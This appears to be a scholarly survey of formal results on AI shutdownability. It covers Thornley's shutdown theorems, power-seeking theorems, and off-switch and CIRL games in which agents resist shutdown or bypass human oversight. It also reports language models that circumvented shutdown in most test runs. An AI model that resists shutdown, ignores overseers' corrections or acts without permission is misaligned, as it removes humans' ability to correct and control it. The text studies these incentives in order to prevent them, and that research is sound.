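- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: the agent does not care whether it tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: moving probability between two equally good prospects changes nothing.
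- *Transitivity*.
- *Better chances*: for p > q, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

If the agent prefers U to P, the better chances condition implies that it wants the lowest available probability of P, so it tries to prevent the pressing. If it prefers P to U, it tries to cause the pressing. Preventing and leaving lead to slightly different histories, since only preventing involves tampering, and the proof uses the other conditions to show that this difference doesn't matter to the agent.

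Nothing here requires the agent to maximise expected utility or to have complete preferences. Completeness matters only for Thornley's argument that useful agents will usually prefer either U or P, as the research agent does, with a preference between the two careers in at least 30 of 36 pairs.

His theorem about patience also requires completeness. Suppose the research agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down straight after today's work or idles for a day first. By transitivity, it prefers finding no facts today and 101 tomorrow to finding 50 today and then shutting down. It would therefore give up 50 facts to postpone its shutdown by a day, and a more patient agent would give up more.

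### What a few gaps or cycles change

The button theorem doesn't assume completeness, so it still holds if the agent has a few preferential gaps. The result about the 36 pairs weakens only in proportion to the number of gaps. Transitivity still allows exact indifference in at most six pairs, so an agent with three gaps has a preference in at least 27. The proof about patience covers three cases: the agent prefers continuing, prefers shutting down, or is indifferent. A gap is a fourth case, in which the proof fails, but only for the particular courses of events between which the agent has the gap. Gaps remove the incentive altogether only if they lie between every short career and every long one, as POST requires.

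Cycles do damage only in certain places. Let L be the prospect of leaving the button alone but facing the lower probability f of a press. The last part of the proof runs:

1. Preventing is exactly as good as L, by the two indifference conditions.
2. L is better than leaving, by better chances.
3. Preventing is therefore better than leaving, by transitivity.

Cyclic comparisons of jokes or city populations do not affect this chain. If the agent's preferences among these lotteries were intransitive, the proof would fail, but the agent might still tamper with the button. Thornley suggests that designers could perhaps train useful agents to violate transitivity, but finds it hard to see how this would keep them shutdownable.

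For an agent with a utility function, we can calculate how much error the warning tolerates. Preventing the press gains it

(g − f) × (u(U) − u(P))

If the agent's valuation of each action is off by at most δ, it still prevents the press whenever this gain exceeds 2δ. Suppose tampering reduces the chance of a press from 50% to zero, and continued operation is worth 10 more than shutdown. The gain is 5, so only errors of 2.5 or more could change the agent's choice. For the knife-edge agent, which gained 0.0005, errors of 0.00025 would be enough. The more an agent gains by preventing the press, the larger the errors needed to overturn the prediction.

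The same formula applies to an agent that slightly dislikes tampering. A dislike worth 1 doesn't outweigh a gain of 5. Thornley worries that an aversion strong enough in training could be too weak when the agent meets an unprecedented opportunity. The aversion might also cover only the methods that developers trained against, such as blocking access to the button, not others, such as building a decoy. Thorstad replies that designers need to instil this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to defy their requests.

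The theorem concerns deterministic choices, so an agent that chooses randomly can fall outside it and still be unsafe. The three models that circumvented shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs do not count as shutdown-averse, because they sometimes complied. They may also have lacked a stable preference against shutdown. According to Thorstad, DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. Telling them that a more capable system would replace them had the same effect.

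### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The power-seeking theorems ask what agents would do under most of the goals they might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and its actions determine the probabilities of reaching each one. They define the power of a state s as

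POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V* is the most discounted reward that an agent starting there can obtain. E averages over many reward functions, so a powerful state is one from which an agent could achieve many different goals.

Their main theorem requires a symmetry in the environment: after some states are relabelled, one set of long-run outcomes must contain a copy of another. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards to different states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying active leads to many possible long-run outcomes. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will therefore avoid shutdown under most of these reassignments.

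The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, dying is best in only two of the six possible orders.

Turner and colleagues' theorem assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, which they acknowledge trained systems rarely achieve. It also needs an exact symmetry, which irregular randomness in the environment can destroy. They leave cases where sets of outcomes are only "almost similar" to future work.

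Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. Let θ be the setting that determines an agent's goal, such as its reward function, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that it chooses an outcome in set A. The agent is *retargetable* from A to B if there are n rearrangements φ₁, …, φₙ such that

whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), p(B | φᵢθ) > p(A | φᵢθ) for every i

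and the rearranged settings are permissible and all different. In words, whenever the agent favours A, there are n ways of rearranging its goal that make it favour B. It follows that at least n times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A.

The condition holds for some very irrational agents. For each of these rules, the table shows how many of the six Pac-Man orders make survival more likely than death:

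| Rule | Survival likelier | Tie | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Logit choice, τ = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

For every rule except the last, the chance of survival, averaged over the six orders, is exactly two thirds. An agent that minimises its utility survives as often as one that maximises it, so this kind of irrationality offers no protection. But we can infer little about an agent's motives from this result, since the random chooser survives two thirds of the time only because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

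The counting argument also works when there are some exceptions. Suppose one in ten of the rearrangements that should make the agent favour B fails to do so. Each setting that favours A then yields an average of 0.9n different settings that favour B. With n = 4, the guaranteed ratio falls from 4:1 to 3.6:1, so this warning weakens only in proportion to the violation.

The theorem may not apply to an incompetent agent, however. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no change to its reward can make it leave. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can probably be retargeted by changing its reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, the tendency would grow with capability even if agents never became perfectly rational.

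### Trained agents

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár apply this reasoning to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose a trained agent meets a new state in which it can shut down or go somewhere else that it never visited in training. Let θ be a reward function under which shutting down is optimal. Choose a *recurrent* state, meaning one to which the agent can always return, and swap its reward with that of shutdown:

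θ′(shutdown) = θ(recurrent), θ′(recurrent) = θ(shutdown)

The swap doesn't affect any reward the agent received in training, so training can't distinguish θ from θ′. But if γ is close enough to 1, shutting down is no longer optimal under θ′, because the agent can collect the recurrent reward repeatedly but enters the shutdown state only once.

For example, suppose shutdown earns 10 once, and a room earns 0.05 for each step spent there. After the swap, shutdown earns 0.05 and the room earns 10 per step. If reaching the room takes 20 steps longer than shutting down, an agent with γ = 0.9 values going there at about 12 and avoids shutdown. With γ = 0.7, going there is worth only about 0.03, so the agent still shuts down.

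With nine such rooms, every reward function that favours shutdown has nine equally trainable counterparts that don't. If all are equally likely, the agent has at most a 10% chance of shutting down. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, arguing that models generalise from similar cases. If generalisation made each shutdown-favouring function 100 times as likely as each of its counterparts, the limit would rise to 92%. The prediction therefore depends far more on how training generalises than on whether the agent optimises perfectly.

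### How strong are the tendencies?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions how much we could predict about even a perfectly rational agent. He supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it would choose a given option from a menu of n with a probability above 1/n. This is a low bar, because with ten options, an 11% chance of choosing the self-preserving one would meet it.

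Gallow finds that the agent tends towards only three kinds of choices: those that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, although in particular decisions these may overlap with having more choices later. He concludes that these biases support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best.

He also separates the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but trying to become one takes time and usually fails. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by gathering resources first. So we can't infer that an agent will seek power just because power would be useful to it.

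*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that they will, but that it has limited predictive use because in many situations no option gives clearly more power than another. The prediction is likely to be more reliable for agents that have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that results about avoiding shutdown don't establish that an agent would pursue its goals in catastrophic ways. It also argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.

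These objections would apply equally to a perfectly rational agent. Gallow's results also depend on an agent's desires being drawn at random, but developers don't choose goals that way. Training might make dangerous goals much rarer than a random draw would, or more common if it rewards agents for completing long tasks despite interruptions.

### When does a safe agent stay safe?

Developers test agents in one environment and deploy them in another, so they also need to know when good behaviour carries over. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna define safety as not resisting shutdown and prove that it is stable in two cases. For nearly optimal policies, a small enough change to the environment doesn't make the agent take longer to shut down. For a second class of policies, which covers some ways of modelling language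 models, they bound how quickly the probability of not shutting down can grow as the environment changes. In other natural cases, an arbitrarily small change can produce a policy that never shuts down.

A small reduction in an agent's chance of shutting down can matter a little or a lot, depending on the original chance. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, and a new environment reduces this to 9%. The chance that it is still running after 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. But if its original chance was 1% per step, the same one-point reduction means it never shuts down. An exactly indifferent agent has no margin for even a tiny change.

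### Competence without perfection

Some theorems already cover imperfect agents. They show that any agent with limited regret must contain a model of its environment. This matters for shutdown because ignorance can prevent an agent from resisting. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system that can't resist shutdown partly because it doesn't know that anyone could shut it down.

Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that any agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training. When the agent's regret (how far it falls short of optimal performance) is small, the possible error in its model grows roughly in proportion to that regret.

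*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and others, considers agents that pursue goals with many steps. Here the regret δ means that the agent's chance of achieving a goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. To see how a tester could extract a model from the agent's choices, suppose a lever works with an unknown probability p. The agent will pull it n times and must first pick one of two goals: that the lever works at most k times, or that it works more than k times. A perfect agent picks the likelier goal, so its choice switches when k is close to np, which reveals p. An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late, but only while its chosen goal is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. The error in the estimate of p is therefore at most about

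√(2p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)))

For a lever that works half the time, this gives:

| Regret δ | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.0071 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.0224 |

A regret of 10% raises the bound on the error in p by only about 5%, and even an agent with a regret of 90% reveals p accurately if it can handle long enough goals. Savage's theorem requires its axioms to hold exactly, and the probabilities it derives may be badly wrong. In the result discussed here, the agent's success limits how far the model can differ from the real environment.

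The conclusion seems to hold even when the assumption fails. In the paper's experiments, some agents had the maximum possible regret on certain goals, so no useful worst-case bound applied to them. The average error of the recovered models still shrank at about the same rate, in proportion to 1/√n. Good average performance was enough, but it guaranteed only a low average error, so the model could still be wrong about a rarely used part of the environment.

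An agent that performs well on many long tasks in a building with an off switch has therefore probably learned what the switch does, if some of those tasks depend on it. This doesn't mean the agent wants to disable the switch. The theorem also doesn't apply to myopic agents, which plan only one step ahead, but such agents would be much less useful.

### Does slight irrationality offer any protection?

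Random error makes a dangerous agent less reliable, but this helps its operators only if they can tolerate an occasional failure. Suppose an agent is so noisy that it tampers with its shutdown button at only 1% of opportunities. After 300 opportunities, the chance that it has tampered at least once is 95%. The same noise could also make an otherwise safe agent tamper now and then.

Departures from the conditions help when they are large and affect the right choices. Impatience is an example. An agent that earns the same reward at every step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, would give up to 99 steps' worth of reward to avoid permanent shutdown. With γ = 0.9, it would give up at most nine. Operators could then deter tampering with a penalty larger than nine steps' worth of reward, but the agent would also neglect any project whose rewards came much later. Thornley describes this as a trade-off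 between patience and shutdownability.

An agent's violation of one of his conditions is not reassuring by itself. Current language models have cycles in their preferences, so they almost certainly violate transitivity, but we still have no idea what they would do about the shutdown button.

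## How much human error can deference to an off switch withstand?

An agent that is trying to serve a human but is unsure what she wants has less reason to resist shutdown, because it can learn something about its own goal from her decision to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that such an agent never loses by leaving the off switch in the hands of a perfectly rational human. Real people make mistakes, and how many an agent will tolerate depends largely on how sure it is that its plan is good.

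### The game

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants to maximise her utility and has three options:

- *Act* without asking, which yields U.
- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Wait*, which means announcing the plan and leaving the off switch working. The human then either lets the robot act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

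A perfectly rational human lets the robot act exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both on average.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking outright because Alice would prevent the bad bookings.

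The proof doesn't depend on the independence axiom, because it compares the options case by case. A robot that violates independence will still wait for a perfect human, as long as it never rejects an option that is at least as good in every case and better in some.

### A robot with no doubts

If the robot is certain of U, waiting lowers its expected utility by |U| times the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that waiting is optimal for this robot only if the human is perfectly rational. Even then the robot is merely indifferent, since it already knows what she will decide. If she errs once in a million decisions, waiting lowers its expected utility by a millionth of |U|, and the robot bypasses her. An arbitrarily small deviation is enough to break the indifference, as it was for the agent that valued shutdown and continued operation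 equally.

The result depends on the human having some chance of error even when the right choice is clear. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also consider a human who can't distinguish options whose utilities differ by less than some threshold, but always chooses correctly when the difference is larger. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences then does worse by waiting only when the difference is below that threshold. They also show that if communication has any cost, such a robot will bypass even a perfectly rational human.

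### A noisy human and an uncertain robot

Now let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is worth the average of U × π(U). If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a standard identity gives

E[U π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

where π′ is the slope of π. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and the result is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π]. In both cases |μ| is multiplied by the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, so

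incentive to wait = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The last term is how much value the robot would lose by waiting if the human's corrections were random. The other term is the benefit of her knowledge. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, σ², and with E[π′], which measures how strongly her decisions respond to the action's value. If she is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, E[π′] is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

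They model the human with the logit formula, but the result also holds for normally distributed errors, which make the arithmetic easier. Suppose μ is 1 and the human's errors have a standard deviation of 1:

| Robot's uncertainty σ | Benefit of her knowledge | Cost of corrections | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.33 | +0.32 |

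The same human therefore gets deference from the most uncertain robot but not from the other two.

A logit human rarely errs when the stakes are high, which limits how much a robot can lose by waiting for her decision. If the robot is certain that its action has utility U, its expected loss from waiting is |U| times her error rate. This is never more than about 0.28β, where β is the noise in her choices. The same limit holds for an uncertain robot, because averaging over its beliefs can't make the loss larger. A small built-in reward for waiting could therefore preserve deference. If her error rate is the same at all stakes, there is no such limit, because the loss grows in proportion to |U|.

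### Confidence erodes deference

A simpler case makes the threshold exact. Suppose an action is worth −1 with probability p and +1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision at rate e in either case. Then

- waiting is worth (1 − p)(1 − e) − pe = 1 − p − e;
- acting is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

If the action is more likely good than bad, the robot defers to the human exactly when e ≤ p, that is, when the human is no more likely to be wrong than the robot is. If each question also reduces the payoff by c, the condition becomes e + c ≤ p.

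The tolerance is greater if the possible harm is larger than the benefit. If the bad outcome is worth −L instead of −1, and the robot would otherwise act, it waits when

e/(1 − e) ≤ pL/(1 − p)

| Chance of harm p | Error tolerated if harm equals benefit | Error tolerated if harm is ten times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

For a robot that remains uncertain, human error weakens the guarantee gradually. When the values range from −40 to 60, Rob would ask Alice even if she answered wrongly 30% of the time. In Neth's other version, the values range from −10 to 90, and Rob stops asking once her error rate exceeds about 1.2%. Neth adds that at any error rate above zero, Rob won't ask if he is confident enough.

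Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that a request to stop is credible evidence of a possible catastrophe. According to the formula, if p is 0.1% and the human errs 1% of the time, the human's objection raises the probability of harm to 9%. The robot would then stop only if it considered the harm more than about ten times larger than the benefit. Thorstad's argument therefore works for robots that give enough weight to rare disasters. But as Neth points out, the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify such weights correctly in advance.

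Learning also reduces deference. Suppose the robot consults the human about an action it would have taken if it could not ask her, and she approves. If the same decision comes up again and her errors are independent, one objection would only cancel out the earlier approval. The robot would return to its original beliefs and act anyway, so it has no reason to let a single further answer decide the matter. This is a simple case of what Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call the problem of *fully updated deference*, in which a robot that has learned all it can about human preferences may have no uncertainty left to make it defer.

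Designers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful. If the true chance of harm is 0.1% and the human errs 5% of the time, always waiting for the human reduces the average value of an action from 0.998 to 0.949. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead covers when to use limited human oversight, and its approach doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences.

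### False alarms matter more than oversights

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of normal beliefs and logit errors. They describe the situation with five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Rearranging their formula, the robot prefers waiting to acting when

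P(bad) × average harm × P(she stops a bad action) ≥ P(good) × average benefit × P(she stops a good action)

The left side is the harm Alice would prevent, and the right side is the benefit she would block by mistake. For the more confident version of Rob, the possible harm is 0.5 and the possible benefit is 40.5. If Alice never rejects a good booking but overlooks 90% of bad ones, asking gains 0.05, so Rob still asks. If she catches every bad booking but rejects 2% of good ones, asking gains 0.5 and loses 0.81, so Rob books without asking. A confident robot will therefore defer to a careless supervisor more readily than to an overcautious one. *Human Control* (2023) proves that robots of this kind meet a formal standard for shutdown under four conditions, including that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed.

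The five numbers are sufficient only if the human's reliability doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is. Suppose bad actions are equally likely to do 1 or 99 units of harm, and the human stops only the more harmful ones. She stops half the bad actions, so the formula implies that she prevents half the harm, but she prevents 99% of it. For people who make most of their mistakes in minor cases, the formula underestimates the value of waiting.

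Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone who sometimes minimises her own utility. But when she has only two options, any mistake means choosing the worse one, although the model would be odd if she had many.

In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the human first sends the robot a set of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers, and the robot estimates her utility from them. She can also have several utility functions at once, so that some options are incomparable. The results are much the same, in that waiting for an error-prone human is always worse for a robot that is certain of her preferences, but depends on the case for an uncertain one. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often in this setting because several utility functions are harder to learn than one.

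### Errors in the robot's own reasoning

Once the human can err, she may block a good action, so waiting for her decision can turn out worse than acting immediately. The robot's attitude to risk then matters. Neth points out that agents that violate independence by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them.

This doesn't always make them less safe. In the example with outcomes of +1 and −1, waiting cuts the chance of the worst outcome from p to pe, so such a robot would wait more readily than an expected utility maximiser. If its alternative to asking is to switch itself off, it might do that rather than risk a mistaken approval, but then it would stay off. The danger is greater when a mistaken shutdown is the worst outcome, as it might be for a robot delivering urgent medicine.

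Neth's other concern is that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic robot should expect to process some answers wrongly. If the probability of such failures is above zero, however small, there is some situation in which the robot should refuse free information, so a guarantee covering every situation fails. But in a particular decision, these failures have an effect similar to slightly more human error. If the human errs 1% of the time and the robot independently reverses 1% of her answers, the combined error rate is 1.98%, and the robot waits if p is at least that large.

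A simulation by Benavoli and colleagues suggests that rough updating can be good enough. In each of 1,000 runs, a robot estimated a human's utility from 30 noisy choices. It never deferred when it used only a single best estimate. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that tracked its uncertainty, and the cruder methods led to decisions similar to those of the most accurate one.

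### When the robot's model leaves out the truth

The robot's decision depends on its estimates of p and e, which may be wrong. Suppose the human errs 1% of the time and the true chance of harm is 20%, but the robot thinks the chance of harm is 0.1%. It acts without asking, which is worth 0.6 on average, although waiting would have been worth 0.79. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a wrong model of either human preferences or human behaviour can make a robot overconfident and so less obedient. The robot will disobey even the first order it receives if that order is not the best choice under any of the preferences it considers possible.

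*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which the human makes no errors. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot calculates the gamble's value as either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain which value is correct, but it prefers the gamble either way, so nothing the human says can change its choice.

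In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the gamble loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other case yields more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. An off switch that the robot may choose to ignore makes no difference. If shutdown is hard-coded, the human can recommend the safe action and switch the robot off if it takes the gamble, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a way around the switch, the losses return. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately, and some incentive for the robot to keep it.

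The faulty robot stops deferring suddenly here because it gives no probability to the truth. A robot that gave even a 1% probability to a harm 50 times as large as the benefit would defer to a human who erred up to about a third of the time. Including the right possibility in the robot's model is therefore more important than giving it exactly the right probability, but designers will find it hard to list every mistake they might have made.

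### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption while keeping the human perfectly rational. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. It knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the human knows which version of the operating system she has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code yields:

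| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should approve only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the human, even though the human never makes a mistake and shares the assistant's goals.

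Giving the human more information can make this worse. In a variant, there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant to always wait. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and wait only with type B code. She then knows that any code she is asked about is type B, and can limit her rejections to version 1.0. The average rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant defers less often. Always waiting would now give 1.17, so the human could keep full control if she accepted an average 0.17 lower.

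Communication solves the problem if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. In the original example, it could report the type of code and always wait, for an average of 2. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues prove that allowing the assistant one more possible message can change the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a failure that depends on how the human interprets a question from the robot. A warehouse robot discovers that a shelf bracket is about to give way, so retrieving an item at high speed has an expected value of −840. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, which makes the expected value +49 by her estimate, and she would intervene only if she put the chance above 34%. The robot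 expects her to approve if it asks, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it retrieves the item without asking. If they had agreed that the robot would ask only when it had found a hazard, she would stop it whenever it asked.

### More than one decision

The basic game ends after one action, so the robot loses no future opportunities by shutting down. The essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. When the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, it learns that the action is bad but stays on to propose the other one in the next round. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this, because the robot can then take an order to shut down as evidence that neither action is worthwhile.

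The essay also notes that people find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so a robot that asks about whole plans should expect more mistaken answers. Asking about every small step would make the answers more reliable but take up more of the person's time.

In the paper's examples, disobedient robots usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human rejected. The paper suggests that deference may therefore "fail gracefully". This seems right for a robot that ignores an order to shut down but still treats it as evidence against its plan. It does not hold for Carey's faulty robot, which takes the gamble whatever the human says.

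## Can an agent that is only roughly neutral about shutdown still be shut down?

Thornley proposes training agents that don't care about when their operators shut them down. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to change the timing, so it should leave the off switch alone even if its other goals are bad. His proof assumes that the agent meets certain premises exactly, but a trained model will meet them only roughly. Some steps of the proof still hold when the premises are slightly off, but others fail with any deviation.

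### From POST to neutrality

A *trajectory* is a possible course of events up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. POST has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The second part requires preferential gaps of unlimited size. An agent that earns money for its user may prefer a two-step trajectory that earns $5 to a two-step trajectory that earns $4, but no amount of money can make it prefer a two-step trajectory to a one-step trajectory.

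Outside training, agents choose between lotteries over trajectories. In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

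An expected utility maximiser resists. A POST agent should allow shutdown, because resisting costs it a paperclip at either length and only makes the longer trajectory more likely. The argument has five steps:

- *Same-length lotteries.* Two lotteries are same-length if they give a positive probability to exactly the same lengths, as both options above do. Three further conditions, one of which rules out preference cycles, extend POST to lotteries: the agent has preferences only between same-length ones.
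- *No costly shifts.* If the agent has no preference between several prospects, it won't pay to change their probabilities. Someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
- *Neutrality.* It follows that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. If one option is at least as good as another at every length and better at some length, the agent always chooses it.
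- *Maximality.* Among many options, the agent never picks one that it likes less than another available option, and it picks at random from the rest.
- *Resisting is costly.* Resistance uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. Thornley argues that this is almost always true.

Together these imply that the agent never resists shutdown when resisting is costly.

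The definition of same-length lotteries distinguishes sharply between a tiny probability and zero. Thornley argues that a competent agent never assigns zero probability to any trajectory length, since no evidence could then raise it. But a model that rounded a 0.1% chance of early shutdown down to zero would no longer treat resisting and allowing shutdown as same-length lotteries. It would have no preference between them, so it would choose at random and might resist half the time.

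Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, argue that training will instil the condition against costly shifts, because an agent that violates it wastes resources. A person who bribes the ice cream seller on Tuesdays, for example, could have got the same overall mix of flavours for free by choosing differently on Mondays, when the choice was open. But this argument applies only if the agent faces both kinds of situation. By Thornley's own account, a competent agent in deployment never gets a free choice between different lengths, so the pressure to avoid costly shifts would have to come from training that includes both free choices and costly shifts.

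### From neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality is silent when each option is better at a different length. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Investing is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late. To cover such cases, Thornley derives Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ)

Here uᵢ(Xᵢ) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at length i, and the sum runs over all possible lengths without weighting them by their probabilities. Investing scores 0 + 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests.

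The proof assumes that the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among trajectories of the same length. This gives a separate utility function for each length, which the designers put on a common scale by training the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. Both have a 50% chance of early shutdown, but one pays $1 only if shutdown is early and the other pays $1 only if it is late. A dollar then counts equally at both lengths. By choosing other scales, designers could make the agent act as though it faced any fixed set of shutdown probabilities they liked.

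In the investment example, the rest of the proof runs:

1. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers investing to a slightly worse lottery that pays $0 or $2.90 and makes both lengths equally likely.
2. By the common scale, moving $1.40 from late to early makes no difference to the agent. The lottery now pays $1.40 or $1.50.
3. This is better at both lengths than taking the dollar, so Neutrality applies again.
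4. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar.

Small errors in the common scale weaken this part of the guarantee only in proportion to their size. Suppose the agent's exchange rate is slightly off, so each transfer between lengths can lose up to η of utility. With n lengths, n − 1 transfers are always enough, so the agent still chooses X if X's total exceeds Y's by more than (n − 1)η. Transitivity and Neutrality still have to hold exactly.

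### Certain choices and random ones

Thornley counts an agent as preferring an option only if it chooses that option with certainty, and he treats any random choice as a lack of preference. This makes the second half of POST, which requires no preference between trajectories of different lengths, much easier to satisfy than the first, which requires preferences between trajectories of the same length. A 44/56 split between short and long trajectories satisfies the second half as well as an even split does. A language model that samples its answers gives almost every option some probability, so it trivially passes the second half but fails the first.

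The proof of Neutrality+ needs indifference, which is an even stricter condition. An indifferent agent chooses randomly between two options, but the slightest improvement to one must make it choose that option with certainty. No model whose choice probabilities change smoothly can meet this condition.

The obvious repair is to set a threshold, for example by counting a preference whenever the agent chooses X at least 99% of the time. If the agent follows the logit model, the threshold affects different steps of the proof in different ways.

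Preferences remain transitive. If the agent chooses A over B at least 99% of the time, A's utility exceeds B's by at least 4.6τ. If it also chooses B over C at least 99% of the time, A's utility exceeds C's by at least 9.2τ, so it chooses A over C at least 99.99% of the time.

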